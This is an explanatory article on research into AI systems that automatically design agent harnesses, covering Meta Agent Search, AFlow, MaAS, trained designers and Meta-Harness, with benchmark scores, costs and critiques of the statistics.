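# Automated design of AI agent architectures, and whether it could speed up agent progress

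## What is an agent architecture, and what does it mean to automate its design?

Automated design of agent architectures is a line of research in which AI systems write, test and revise the software that surrounds other AI models. Those models are foundation models, which are large trained networks, usually language models that continue the text they receive. On its own, a foundation model answers one request and retains nothing afterwards. An AI agent is a foundation model plus code that lets it take several steps, run programs, look things up and act on a task. Engineers have mostly designed that code. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) named the area, usually shortened to ADAS, and proposed having a model design the code instead.

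Researchers use different names for the surrounding code. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, call it the "harness", which they define as everything in an agent except the model. For example, Anthropic's documentation, cited in *What makes a harness a harness* (2026), describes its coding product, Claude Code, as the harness and Claude as the model inside it. Other researchers, including Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, prefer "scaffold". An agent's architecture is the way its harness arranges model calls, tools, memory and control flow.

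### From one question to an agent

Hu and colleagues illustrate one of their benchmarks with a school maths problem that asks how many pets live in a neighbourhood with 60 dogs, two cats for every dog, and 12 fewer rabbits than dogs and cats combined. The simplest way to use a model here is to send it the problem and display the reply. *Harnessing LLMs for Reliable Academic Supervision* (2026) points out that even this takes a trivial harness, because some code has to format the input and show the output.

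A first improvement is to have the model write out its working: 120 cats, so 180 dogs and cats, so 168 rabbits, so 348 pets. A language model produces text piece by piece, each based on what came before, so later steps can build on the intermediate results it has written. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) got this behaviour by placing eight worked examples before the question.

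A single chain of reasoning can still go wrong, for instance by stopping at the 168 rabbits. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) sampled many chains for the same question, with some randomness in the wording, and took the most common final answer. With 40 samples, Google's PaLM-540B model improved from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that if each independent sample is more than 50% likely to be right, the probability that the majority is right approaches 100% as samples are added. At 60% per sample, five votes already give about 68%. A model that is right only 30% of the time can also gain, provided its wrong answers are spread across many alternatives. But if the model's most likely answer is wrong, adding votes makes that answer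 more likely to win.

How the code counts the votes also matters. Wang and colleagues weighted each answer by the probability that the model assigned to it, adjusted for length. Summing the weights for each distinct answer gave 74.1% accuracy, about the same as a plain count. Averaging them instead, a one-line change in the code, gave 22.1%.

Another addition is criticism. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a model writes a draft, comments on it, and then revises it with all earlier drafts and comments in view. The loop ends when the comments meet a stopping condition or after four rounds. GPT-4's score on writing a sentence that must contain up to 30 given concepts rose from 15 to 45, but its maths score only rose from 92.9 to 93.1. The problem was the criticism, since ChatGPT's feedback in 94% of the maths cases was that everything looked good. When an outside source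 told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain on maths exceeded 5 points.

In debate, which Du and colleagues introduced in 2023, several copies of a model read and respond to one another's solutions. Hu and colleagues built a version with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, in which each copy played a different expert. It scored 39.0% on multilingual school maths, against 28.0% for step-by-step reasoning alone. On a reading comprehension benchmark it did worse, scoring 60.6 against 64.2. The best arrangement therefore depends on the task, and someone has to work out which arrangement suits each task.

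The designer also has to choose how many samples to draw and how many rounds to run, and no theory determines these numbers. Wang and colleagues drew 40 samples, while Hu and colleagues drew 5 in their version of the same method. Madaan and colleagues allowed four rounds of revision, Hu and colleagues allowed five, and the debates ran for two rounds.

The architectures described so far are workflows, in which code largely sets the sequence of model calls in advance. Tools make that sequence less fixed. If the model writes a short program to count the pets, the harness can run it and put the result into the model's next input. Once the model's output also decides what happens next, such as opening a file, running a test or stopping, the harness becomes a loop with no fixed length. It then needs memory, because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window),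 and some code must choose what goes there. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes this as the whole job of a harness, which is to supply, at every step, everything useful for the task and nothing irrelevant or misleading.

Barbaste and colleagues read the source code of eleven coding agents, including Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source OpenHands, Aider and Mini-SWE-Agent. Engineers have built a very wide range of architectures.

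| Part of the harness | A small version | A large version |
|---|---|---|
| Loop | Mini-SWE-Agent: a simple loop around one command-line tool | OpenHands: a stored log of every event, with actions running in parallel |
| Tools | Mini-SWE-Agent: the command line only | Claude Code: 43 separate tools |
| Memory | Mini-SWE-Agent: the full history, without limit | Codex: notes that the agent itself maintains across sessions |
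| Safety | Mini-SWE-Agent: limits on cost and steps | Codex: written rules, a model that reviews approvals, and an isolated environment |
| Coordination | Aider: a single agent | Claude Code: agents that start further agents |

Mini-SWE-Agent fits in roughly 100 lines of code. Its developers report that it scores in the same range as systems a thousand times larger on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. The scores show that a small harness can work, but they can't be used to rank the designs because they are self-reported and come from different models and dates.

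Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, studied 13 open-source coding agents and concluded that they combine a few basic loops rather than fall into distinct types. Barbaste and colleagues list some of these loops: reason and act, generate and repair, plan and execute, and retry. Because the loops can be combined freely, there are far more possible designs than a team can try. In March 2026, Lee, Nair and colleagues wrote in *Meta-Harness* that people still design harnesses largely by hand, inspecting failures, adjusting a rule and repeating this on a handful of candidates. *A Comprehensive Survey of Self-Evolving AI Agents* (Fang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) had also described most agent systems as largely designed by hand.

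### Design as a search problem

Hu and colleagues restate the engineer's job as an optimisation problem with three components. The search space is the set of possible agents, the search algorithm selects which of them to try, and the evaluation function scores each one tried.

A small example makes this concrete. Suppose the task is school maths and only three settings may vary: the number of sampled answers (1, 5 or 10), the rounds of criticism and revision for each answer (0, 1 or 2), and whether the model may run code. The search space then holds 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 architectures. The evaluation function runs a design on questions with known answers and returns the share it gets right. Lee and colleagues write the goal as

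$$H^* = \arg\max_H \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim X,\; \tau \sim p_M(H,x)} \; r(\tau, x)$$

Here M is the model, which stays fixed, and H is a harness. A task x comes from the range of tasks X, τ is the record of the model working on x inside H, and r is the score for that record. The best harness, H*, has the highest average score.

Designers can't run every possible task, so they estimate the average from a sample, called the validation set. Hu and colleagues used 128 validation questions for three of their four question-answering benchmarks. The simplest search algorithm would try all 18 designs on all 128 questions. Each round of revision takes two model calls, one to criticise and one to rewrite, so a design with n samples and r rounds makes n(1 + 2r) calls per question. The whole search would take 36,864 calls, not counting any that the code tool adds.

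The winner's score will be too high. On 128 questions, the score of a design that is right half the time has a standard error of about 4.4 percentage points. If all 18 designs were equally good and their errors were independent, luck would put the top score about 8 points above that design's true level. The real inflation would be smaller because the designs share the same questions. Researchers therefore keep back a test set of separate tasks that play no part in the search. Hu and colleagues held out 800 questions for the same three benchmarks, which reduces the standard error to about 1.8 points.

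An algorithm that needs less computation starts from a single model call, changes one setting at a time and keeps whatever helps. It can get stuck on a local best, a design that no single change improves. In Self-Refine, criticism by itself added almost nothing in maths, so this search would discard it. It might then never try combining criticism with code that checks the arithmetic, even though a reliable check is what made criticism useful. Hu and colleagues therefore want an algorithm that finds good designs quickly but keeps exploring enough to avoid this.

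The evaluation function needs as much care. A design with ten samples and two rounds of revision uses 50 calls per question, and a function that counts only correct answers will score it above a single call even if it gains only half a point. Hu and colleagues name cost, speed and safety as other things to optimise, but their experiments optimise only performance. Lee and colleagues allow for several goals by keeping every design that no other design beats on all of them.

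Eighteen designs can be listed in full, but once the wording of a prompt can vary, there are too many to list, so the search needs something to propose promising candidates. In ADAS, a foundation model usually does this. The agent that proposes and programs designs is called the meta agent, and the agent it designs to solve the actual task is called the target agent. In Meta Agent Search, Hu and colleagues' algorithm, the meta agent reads an archive of earlier target agents and then writes each new one as code. A meta agent is itself an agent, so its design could also be automated. This could lead to recursive self-improvement, a loop in which each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

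### Prompts, graphs and programs

Most early work searched only over prompts. In OPRO (Yang et al.), a model receives earlier prompts with their scores and writes a new one. Promptbreeder (Fernando et al.) uses an evolutionary method that mutates prompts. Both can find a better wording for the pets question, but neither can add voting to an agent that lacks it, because they don't change the workflow.

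GPTSwarm, from Zhuge and colleagues, automates changes to an agent's workflow. It represents the agent as a graph in which each node is a model call with its prompt and each edge carries text from one call to another. Reinforcement learning adjusts the edges, so the search can produce a workflow in which a critic reads three drafts instead of one, but it cannot write a new tool.

Hu and colleagues search over whole programs. The meta agent writes a Python function that takes in a task and returns an answer, and the function can contain any Python code. Self-Refine, for example, takes about thirty lines. It drafts an answer and calls a critic, then stops if the critic is certain the answer is correct and revises it otherwise. Changing a prompt or a graph is a special case of changing such a program. Code is also practical because people can read it, the search can start from published designs,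 and language models have had a great deal of training in programming, which a custom graph notation would not use.

Hu and colleagues compared their whole-program search with OPRO, which optimises prompts, using GPT-3.5 in the target agents. Their search scored 53.4% on maths against OPRO's 30.6%, and 79.4 against 69.1 on reading comprehension. On general knowledge (69.6% to 67.6%) and graduate-level science (34.6% to 32.9%), the margins of error overlap. The maths gap is too large to be noise, but it can't be attributed to the search space alone, because the two methods also search differently and a program can make many more model calls than a prompt.

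A stronger, theoretical argument for code is that Python is Turing complete, meaning that it can express any computation a computer can carry out, so a search over Python programs could in theory discover any possible agent. This guarantees that every agent can be written as a program, but not that a search will find a good one. If a design has 20 lines and each line has only ten sensible versions, there are 10^20 possible programs, and Hu and colleagues ran their searches for only 25 or 30 iterations. Turing completeness also does not help the evaluation function identify a good agent from a small sample. In practice, Hu and colleagues gave the meta agent a framework of under 100 lines with basic functions, such as one for querying a model, because building these from scratch would be inefficient.

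EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, stored its own problem-solving rules as objects in Lisp, which is also Turing complete, and could rewrite and test them. Ren and colleagues recount that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. Lisp could already express any program, but EURISKO lacked an evaluation function that worked without a person and a language model to propose sensible changes. Language models that can do this are very recent. Lee and colleagues think that their kind of search, in which a coding agent reads the files of all earlier attempts, became practical only around early 2026.

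### The precedents

People who expect automated design to beat design by hand argue largely from the history of machine learning. Computer vision researchers wrote rules by hand for picking out edges and textures until neural networks that learned such features from data replaced those rules. Neural architecture search then automated part of the design of the networks themselves by having an algorithm choose the layers and connections. Hu and colleagues credit it with the best-performing convolutional networks, long the standard for images. In 2019 Clune proposed "AI-generating algorithms", a programme to learn every part of an AI system: its architecture, its learning algorithm and its training environments. That same year, Richard Sutton argued in "The Bitter Lesson" that general methods that exploit growing computation have repeatedly beaten methods built on human insight. Hu and colleagues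 present ADAS as the next example of this pattern and suggest that it may be the fastest path to powerful agents.

This is evidence by analogy. The list contains successes, and a fair test would also count the attempts at automation that failed to beat a competent engineer. Neural architecture search designs a network that will then be trained, whereas most ADAS work arranges calls to a model whose weights stay fixed, so a better arrangement has to draw out ability the model already has. Sutton's argument can even count against automated design, because more computation goes into training the models too, and a model that has learned to check its own arithmetic doesn't need a critic designed by either a person or a meta agent.

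## How does Meta Agent Search invent a new agent?

Hu and colleagues wrote Meta Agent Search as a simple first demonstration of a search over agent designs. The meta agent is GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, and it writes target agents that call GPT-3.5, an older and cheaper model. They ran the search separately on five benchmarks, for 25 iterations on a set of grid puzzles called ARC and 30 on each of four question-answering sets.

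### The loop

For the grid puzzles, Hu and colleagues seeded the archive of agents and their scores with five hand-designed agents: step-by-step reasoning, self-consistency, Self-Refine, debate, and Quality-Diversity, which collects deliberately different answers over three rounds and then combines them. Each iteration then runs as follows.

1. The meta agent receives a prompt containing the whole archive. It replies with an idea for a new agent, a name for it, and the Python code.
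2. The meta agent reviews its own proposal twice, checking that it is new and that the code does what it should.
3. The search program runs the new agent on the validation tasks. If the code crashes, the meta agent receives the error message and tries to repair it, up to five times.
4. The search program adds the agent and its score to the archive, and the next iteration begins.

The Meta Agent Search paper gives the limit as five repairs. Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues (2026) re-ran the search and report in *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* that the limit in the original code is three.

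Agents stay in the archive even if they score badly, so the meta agent can borrow ideas from them in later iterations. This can help the search escape local optima that would trap an algorithm that keeps only improvements. But nothing in the code forces the search to explore. No rule picks which earlier agents to build on, so the balance between refining a good design and trying an unusual one depends on the wording of the prompt and how GPT-4o responds to it.

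The score is also all the meta agent learns from a test. It doesn't see which questions an agent got wrong, or what the agent wrote before giving a wrong answer. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this throws away a lot of information, and suggest letting the meta agent read the logs.

Step 3 runs code that a model has just written and nobody has checked. Hu and colleagues ran it in isolated containers and inspected the agents by hand for harmful behaviour. They thought these models were very unlikely to write overtly malicious code, but they warn in their code repository that such code could still be destructive by mistake.

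### The framework and the prompt

The meta agent writes each target agent as a Python function called "forward". The function sits inside a framework of under 100 lines, whose two main parts are a labelled container for text and a module that calls a model. The container records what the text is, which module wrote it and in which round. To create a module, the meta agent chooses the fields the reply must contain (such as "thinking" and "answer"), a role (such as "Physics Expert") and a temperature, which sets how random the model's output is. When the function calls the module, the framework joins the inputs into a prompt under headings, sends it to the model and splits the reply back into labelled pieces. This lets any module take any other module's output as input, so passing a critic's comments to a solver takes one line of code.

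Hu and colleagues prompt GPT-4o to act as an expert machine learning researcher. They give it the framework's code, the archive, and a description of the benchmark with a sample question. For maths, the sample is the question about the neighbourhood's pets, in Japanese. They ask for "interestingly new" agents that maximise the score, and encourage the model to learn from the archive and draw on academic papers, including those from other fields. The emphasis on interesting agents comes from research on open-ended search, in which researchers use a model's sense of what people would find interesting instead of a formula for novelty.

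Hu and colleagues also included examples of common coding mistakes in the prompt, and found that this improved the agents' code. In the first review, GPT-4o compares its proposal with the archive, replaces it if it isn't innovative, and looks for bugs and redundant steps. In the second, it checks the code against the list of mistakes again. So people still designed much of the system that invents the agents, including the prompt and the two reviews, which stay the same throughout the search.

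People also have to supply the test. According to the instructions in Hu and colleagues' repository, a user searching in a new domain rewrites the function that scores an agent and edits the description in the prompt. The user can also add tools for the agents.

### Three small agents

The resulting agents are short programs with names that tend to exaggerate what the code does. The search on maths produced a "Verified Multimodal Agent", which makes three model calls. The first produces a "visual representation" of the problem, the second checks and corrects it, and the third solves the problem step by step using the corrected version. The framework passes only text between calls, so the visual representation has to be a description or a diagram made of characters.

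The "Multi-Step Peer Review Agent" comes from the search on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Four modules, acting as a physicist, a chemist, a biologist and a generalist, each answer the question. Three critics review each answer, each module revises its answer using their comments, and one last call makes the final decision based on the revised answers. This takes 4 + 12 + 4 + 1 = 21 calls per question.

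The "Divide and Conquer Agent", also from GPQA, splits a question into sub-problems, sends each to an expert and combines the results. But the code assigns the sub-problems in order, so the first goes to the physics expert and the second to the chemistry expert, whatever they are about. Each expert also sees only its own sub-problem, not the original question. An engineer reading the code would probably fix both flaws, but the meta agent receives only a score for the whole program.

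### The best agent on the grid puzzles

ARC, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, is a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019 to test whether a system can learn a new skill from very few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The meta agent's prompt includes a sample puzzle in which a vertical line divides each grid in two and the rule is to fold the right half onto the left.

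Hu and colleagues had the agents write a Python program for the rule instead of filling in the grid directly. They also added two tools to the framework. One runs a program on the example pairs and reports which pairs the program gets right, and the other applies a program to the test grid to get the answer. An agent on ARC can therefore check its work reliably before it answers, which the agents on the maths questions could not do.

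The best agent that the search found is the "Structured Feedback and Ensemble Agent". It works in four stages.

1. Five calls each write a candidate program, at a fairly high temperature so that the programs differ. The harness runs each one on the example pairs and drops any that gets none right.
2. For each surviving program, one call writes "human-like feedback" about common mistakes. Three more calls comment in the roles of experts on efficiency, readability and simplicity.
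3. For each survivor, three calls in a row rewrite the program using the feedback. After each rewrite, the harness runs the new version on the examples and adopts it if it gets at least one right.
4. The harness ranks the programs by how many examples they get right and passes the top three to a final call. That call writes the program that produces the agent's answer.

A survivor costs seven further calls: four for comments and three for rewrites. If k of the five candidates survive, the total is

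$$5 + 7k + 1 = 6 + 7k$$

which is 6 calls if none survive and 41 if all do. In the six-call case, the final call has no programs to look at, so the agent makes five failed attempts and then one more attempt from scratch. Self-consistency, the best hand-designed agent on these puzzles, samples only five answers.

The "structured feedback" in the agent's name comes from one line of code. It joins all the comments together, splits them into words, removes duplicates by turning the words into a set, and joins them up again. This is meant to avoid redundancy, according to a note in the code. But a Python set has no order, so the comment "start at row 1, not row 0" might come out as "not 0 at 1, row start", which no longer indicates which row is right. The same line also scrambles the only feedback that is certain to be accurate, the report on which examples the program got wrong.

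The code has other weaknesses. The experts comment only once, so by the second and third rewrites their comments may be about an outdated version of the program. A rewrite that gets one example right replaces an earlier version even if that version got all of them right. The agent never stops early, even when a candidate has passed every example, and it never runs the last program on the examples before submitting the result.

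It still scored higher than every other agent the search found. One likely reason is that the harness uses the example pairs directly to drop bad programs and rank the rest, and the final call receives unscrambled test reports for the top three. The experts on readability and efficiency may add little, since ARC scores only the output grid. Extra attempts at a rewrite could help even if the advice is gibberish. Hu and colleagues did not remove the parts one at a time, so their results can't show which parts matter. When a search scores only whole programs, a useless part can remain as long as the program around it does well.

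### Where its parts came from

Hu and colleagues traced the design back through the archive. In iteration 3, the meta agent wrote an agent that generates several answers by step-by-step reasoning, refines them and combines the best. Most later designs reused this pattern. The feedback stage combined ideas from three later iterations. The meta agent tried gathering diverse feedback in iteration 5, added experts that judge particular traits such as efficiency and simplicity in iteration 11, and simulated human-like feedback in iteration 12.

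None of these three ideas scored well when it first appeared. A search that kept only improvements would have discarded them, which is the main argument for an archive that keeps everything. Hu and colleagues compare the process to crossover in evolution, where offspring combine traits from different parents.

But this is an account of one run, written after the fact. Later designs would resemble earlier ones in any search where the model reads its previous attempts, whether or not reading them helped. GPT-4o could also have thought of expert reviewers without seeing them in iteration 11, because code review is common and widely written about. The proper test is to compare the search with one that has no growing archive. *Weak-for-Strong* (2025) did this on multilingual maths and found that 30 independently written designs performed about as well.

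### The scores

Hu and colleagues compared the search with seven hand-designed agents on the four question-answering benchmarks: DROP (questions about a passage of text), MGSM (the multilingual school maths set), MMLU (a general-knowledge exam) and GPQA. Five of the agents were the seeds from the grid puzzles. The others were Step-back Abstraction, in which the model first considers the principles behind a question, and Role Assignment, in which it chooses an expert role before answering. All the scores below are from the test sets, with 95% confidence intervals.

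| Benchmark | Validation / test questions | Best hand-designed agent | Best agent from the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (F1 score) | 128 / 800 | Role Assignment, 65.8 ± 0.9 | 79.4 ± 0.8 |
| MGSM (% correct) | 128 / 800 | Debate, 39.0 ± 3.4 | 53.4 ± 3.5 |
| MMLU (% correct) | 128 / 800 | Self-consistency, 65.9 ± 3.2 | 69.6 ± 3.2 |
| GPQA (% correct) | 32 / 166 | Self-Refine, 31.6 ± 3.2 | 34.6 ± 3.2 |
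| ARC (% correct) | 20 / 60 | Self-consistency, 8.0 ± 3.2 | 13.7 ± 3.9 |

F1 measures how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

The gains of 13.6 points on DROP and 14.4 on MGSM are far too large to be noise in the test questions. The gains of 3.7 points on MMLU and 3.0 on GPQA could easily be noise, since the margin of error on each is about 4.5 points if the two scores in each row are independent. Both agents answered the same questions, so comparing them question by question might give a more precise estimate, but Hu and colleagues don't report that comparison.

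Hu and colleagues suggest that the gains differ because GPT-3.5 lacks the knowledge for many of the MMLU and GPQA questions, a problem they expected to diminish as models improved. Their sample MMLU question asks for the name of a bright W-shaped constellation in the northern sky. A model that has never learned about Cassiopeia won't find the name by debating with copies of itself. Their sample DROP question gives the numbers of immigrants from several countries living in Bahrain and asks which two nationalities were equal. The passage contains everything the model needs, so its errors are likely to be slips that a second look can catch. The GPQA scores fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 with step-by-step reasoning scored 29.2%, close to the 25% or so that guessing would score on multiple-choice questions with four options, like the sample. The explanation is still a hypothesis, since Hu and colleagues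 didn't sort the errors into gaps in knowledge and slips.

The ARC result is weaker than it looks. A score of 13.7% is about 8 of the 60 puzzles, against about 5 for self-consistency. Hu and colleagues ran each agent five times on every puzzle, and their confidence interval is as wide as 300 independent attempts would give. But attempts at the same puzzle are not independent, because an agent that fails a puzzle once will probably fail it again, so the true interval is wider. The GPQA interval has the same problem, because each agent also answered every question five times.

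They also ran every discovered ARC agent on the test set and picked the top three by test score, so the choice of winner depended partly on the test set. If all 25 agents had been equally good and the 300 attempts had been independent, luck would have put the best agent 3 or 4 points above its true level. The reported gain over self-consistency is 5.7 points. Self-consistency was itself the best of five agents on the same test, but this offsets only some of the effect, because five agents offer fewer chances for a lucky score than 25.

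The validation set was even smaller, with 20 puzzles, so a gap of 5.7 points is about one puzzle. The archive scores that the meta agent read were therefore a poor guide to which ARC designs were better.

### Starting with an empty archive

Hu and colleagues also ran the search without the seed agents, on the four question-answering sets.

| Benchmark | With seeds | Without seeds |
|---|---|---|
| DROP | 79.4 ± 0.8 | 73.9 ± 0.9 |
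| MGSM | 53.4 ± 3.5 | 67.5 ± 3.3 |
| MMLU | 69.6 ± 3.2 | 68.5 ± 3.3 |
| GPQA | 34.6 ± 3.2 | 32.7 ± 3.2 |

Even without seeds, the search beat the best hand-designed agent on every set, though again by less than the margin of error on MMLU and GPQA. So its success doesn't depend on having human designs to copy from the archive. But it may still depend on what GPT-4o learned about those designs in training. The papers behind the main seed agents appeared in 2022 and 2023, and GPT-4o's training data very probably included material about them. The prompt also describes the model as deeply familiar with the literature on agents.

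On maths, the search scored 14.1 points higher without seeds. Hu and colleagues suggest that having no examples to imitate led the meta agent to explore a wider range of strategies, but the difference could also be due to chance. The confidence intervals account only for random variation in the test questions, not for variation in what GPT-4o writes over 30 iterations. Measuring that would take several runs of the same search. The difference between these two runs is almost as large as the 14.4-point gain over debate that Hu and colleagues report as their main result on maths. Both runs comfortably beat debate, which scored 39.0%, but the gain to expect from a new run is much less certain than the intervals imply.

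### The cost, and the age of the results

One run of search and evaluation cost about $500 in OpenAI fees on ARC and about $300 on each of the other benchmarks. Most of the money went on GPT-3.5, which ran the agents, rather than the more capable GPT-4o, which designed them, because testing takes far more calls than designing. Over 25 iterations, the meta agent makes 75 calls to design and review agents, and at most 125 more for repairs. The 25 agents each attempt 80 puzzles five times, for a total of 10,000 attempts, and one attempt can take dozens of calls. At $500 for the run, each attempt costs about five cents. Three quarters of the attempts were on the test set, so the search itself used only a fraction of the budget. Hu and colleagues noted that the newer GPT-4o mini was already better than GPT-3.5 at less than a third of the price.

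These results are from 2024, and newer models have since beaten GPT-3.5's scores on these benchmarks. Jwalapuram and colleagues repeated the GPQA search in 2026 with the same numbers of validation and test questions, using GPT-5 both to design the agents and to run inside them. GPT-5 scored 87.1% with plain step-by-step reasoning, compared with 34.6% for the best agent built on GPT-3.5. The agent that the new search found scored 85.2%. It cost $832, including the search, compared with $7 for plain step-by-step reasoning.

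The comparison slightly favours the plain method, because Jwalapuram and colleagues report that method's best score from several sets of runs. The two scores' margins of error also overlap. Even so, the result counts against the expectation that searches would gain more on science questions once models had more scientific knowledge. GPT-5 clearly had the knowledge, but the search found nothing better than having GPT-5 reason through each question once. The search also had less room for improvement, since GPT-5 was already answering about 87% of the questions correctly.

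## How have later methods improved the search?

Meta Agent Search has no rule for choosing which earlier design to build on. It also looks for one design to handle every question, relies on a model not trained to design agents, and reports each test result as a single score. Researchers have since worked on all four weaknesses. But they mostly still write the search program by hand and leave it unchanged during the search, even when they train the model it calls.

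### Choosing which design to build on

*AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) also writes agents as code, but it organises the search as a tree. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which became famous through programs that play board games. Each point in the tree is a complete workflow instead of a board position, and each branch is one change to that workflow instead of a move. A change might add a vote or reword a prompt. The search starts from a nearly blank template and runs for up to 20 rounds, each with four steps.

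1. **Select.** The search program picks a workflow to modify, choosing among the three best so far and the blank template.
2. **Expand.** The designer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, makes one change. It sees every earlier change to that workflow, whether each one helped, and logs of the predicted and correct answers.
3. **Evaluate.** The program runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and averages the scores.
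4. **Pass the score back.** The program attaches the result to the parent workflow, so the designer will see it if the search returns to that parent.

The chance of selecting workflow i is

$$P(i) = \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda) \cdot \frac{e^{\alpha (s_i - s_{\max})}}{\sum_{j} e^{\alpha (s_j - s_{\max})}}$$

Here n is the number of candidates, s is a score, λ is the share of the choice that ignores scores, and α sets how strongly scores matter. Zhang and colleagues give λ as 0.2 and α as 0.4, although their appendix swaps the two values. Suppose the four candidates score 90, 88, 85 and 80, with the blank template last. Their chances of being chosen are about 55%, 27%, 12% and 6%. With four candidates, the template's chance never falls below 5%, so the search can always start afresh. The chances also depend on the scale of the scores, and would all be about 25% if the program recorded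 90 as 0.90 and the other scores in the same way.

AFlow also provides ready-made blocks, called operators, for common steps such as voting, reviewing and running tests. These make good designs easier to find, but they also make the search rely partly on human design. On GSM8K, the grade-school maths set, AFlow scored 93.5% with the operators and 93.1% without them. But GSM8K is a poor test of how much the operators help, because a single direct call to the model already scored 92.7%.

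With GPT-4o-mini running the workflows, AFlow averaged 80.3 across six benchmarks, against 76.0 for self-consistency, the best hand-designed method. The largest gain was on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, where AFlow scored 83.4% and the best hand-designed methods scored 73.6%. AFlow's winning workflow for MBPP writes three programs, picks one, tests it, and tries to repair it if the test fails. MBPP has no public tests, so Zhang and colleagues gave the workflow the first test case of each problem. The hand-designed methods don't normally run tests, so part of this gain probably comes from having a test.

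The comparison with Meta Agent Search needs more caution. In Zhang and colleagues' rerun, it averaged 67.2, below the 72.8 of a single direct call. The search starts with step-by-step reasoning and self-consistency in its archive, so it could have scored about 75 by returning one of those. The low score may therefore reflect a problem with the rerun as well as a weaker search algorithm.

AFlow is fairly cheap to run. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports spending about $44 on one search of up to 20 rounds. Other researchers have reused AFlow's selection rule. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026), for example, uses it and adds a second model to criticise and revise each proposal before testing.

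*AgentSquare* (2024) makes the search easier by dividing agents into standard modules. The search can improve one module or combine modules from different agents. If an agent had four modules, with ten known options for each, there would be 10,000 combinations, too many to test. AgentSquare therefore uses a performance predictor, a model that estimates a new agent's score from the scores of earlier ones. This saves test runs, but the predictor is likely to be least reliable on designs unlike those it was given, and those unfamiliar designs may include the most valuable discoveries.

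### A different architecture for each question

The single design with the best average score may waste model calls on easy questions and still be too simple for hard ones. *Multi-agent Architecture Search via Agentic Supernet* (2025) introduces MaAS, which instead learns to choose an architecture for each question.

MaAS starts with a set of building blocks. A small neural network, the controller, reads the question and picks blocks for the architecture one layer at a time. It stops at a maximum depth or when it picks an "exit" block. The harness then runs the resulting architecture and compares its answer with the known one. Training uses the result to adjust the controller's probabilities, and a language model writes suggestions for improving the blocks themselves.

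The question about the neighbourhood's pets might therefore get a single chain of reasoning, while an olympiad problem gets several drafts, a critic and a vote. But the controller chooses the whole architecture before any of it runs, so it has to estimate the difficulty from the question alone and can't add a critic later if the drafts give different answers.

### Training the designer

However many searches GPT-4o runs as the meta agent, it starts the next one no better at designing agents than before.

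*Weak-for-Strong* instead trains a small model to design workflows for a stronger one. The small model writes a workflow in Python, and the stronger model runs it on validation questions. The small model then receives the accuracy and examples of errors, and writes another version. Reinforcement learning on these sequences of attempts makes the small model more likely to repeat choices that led to good workflows. Only the small model's weights change, so the method can be used with strong models that outsiders cannot train.

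*ScoreFlow* (2025) uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of outputs to favour the better one. Here the outputs are workflows, ranked by their scores. Both methods need many scored workflows before the designer improves, so training makes most sense when people will use the designer repeatedly.

### Letting the designer read the logs

Meta-Harness (Lee et al.) lets the designer, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, see everything recorded in earlier tests. The search program saves a folder for each harness it tests, with the harness's code, its scores, and a log of the prompts, tool calls and outputs from the test.

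One test can produce up to 10 million tokens, or pieces of words, far more than the designer can read at once, so it searches the folders with ordinary command-line tools and opens the files it selects. In one run it read a median of 82 files per iteration, split about evenly between code and logs. Lee and colleagues estimate that the earlier methods they compared produced at most 26,000 tokens of feedback per test.

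AFlow uses a formula to choose the parent of each new design, while Meta-Harness lets the designer decide which earlier harnesses to examine and whether to edit one or write something new. Lee and colleagues chose this approach so that the search would improve as coding agents improved. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 iterations and takes a few hours.

The method was tested on three kinds of task. The first was text classification, in which a model receives labelled examples one at a time, stores what it needs, and then labels new cases. Across three datasets, the model had to identify the criminal charge in a legal case, the disease behind a set of symptoms, and the chemicals needed to make a molecule. With the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the best harness averaged 48.6% on the test sets, compared with 40.9% for ACE, a hand-designed system that maintains notes on what it has learned.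 Most of the gain came from the legal cases, where the new harness scored 45% and ACE scored 29%. On chemistry, the new harness did slightly worse, with 14% to ACE's 16%.

The winning design makes a single call to the model. Its prompt lists every possible label, gives the most relevant example of each, and then adds pairs of very similar cases with different labels. For the legal data, these pairs show which details separate two easily confused charges.

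Lee and colleagues also varied what the designer could see. The independent samples in the first row come from a separate comparison on the same task. In that comparison, every method could test the same number of harnesses. All scores are from the search set, the questions that guided the search.

| What the designer saw | Median harness | Best harness |
|---|---|---|
| Only the starting point (independent samples) | 34.0% | 44.2% |
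| Earlier code and scores | 34.6% | 41.3% |
| Earlier code, scores and written summaries | 34.9% | 38.7% |
| Earlier code, scores and full logs | 50.0% | 56.7% |

Showing the designer earlier code and scores worked no better than starting afresh each time. *Weak-for-Strong* similarly found that 30 independent designs did about as well as Meta Agent Search. Together, these results suggest that an archive is of little use to a designer that can't see why its earlier designs failed. However, the evidence on logs comes from only one kind of task, and the comparison controlled for the number of harnesses tested but not for the amount of text the designer read.

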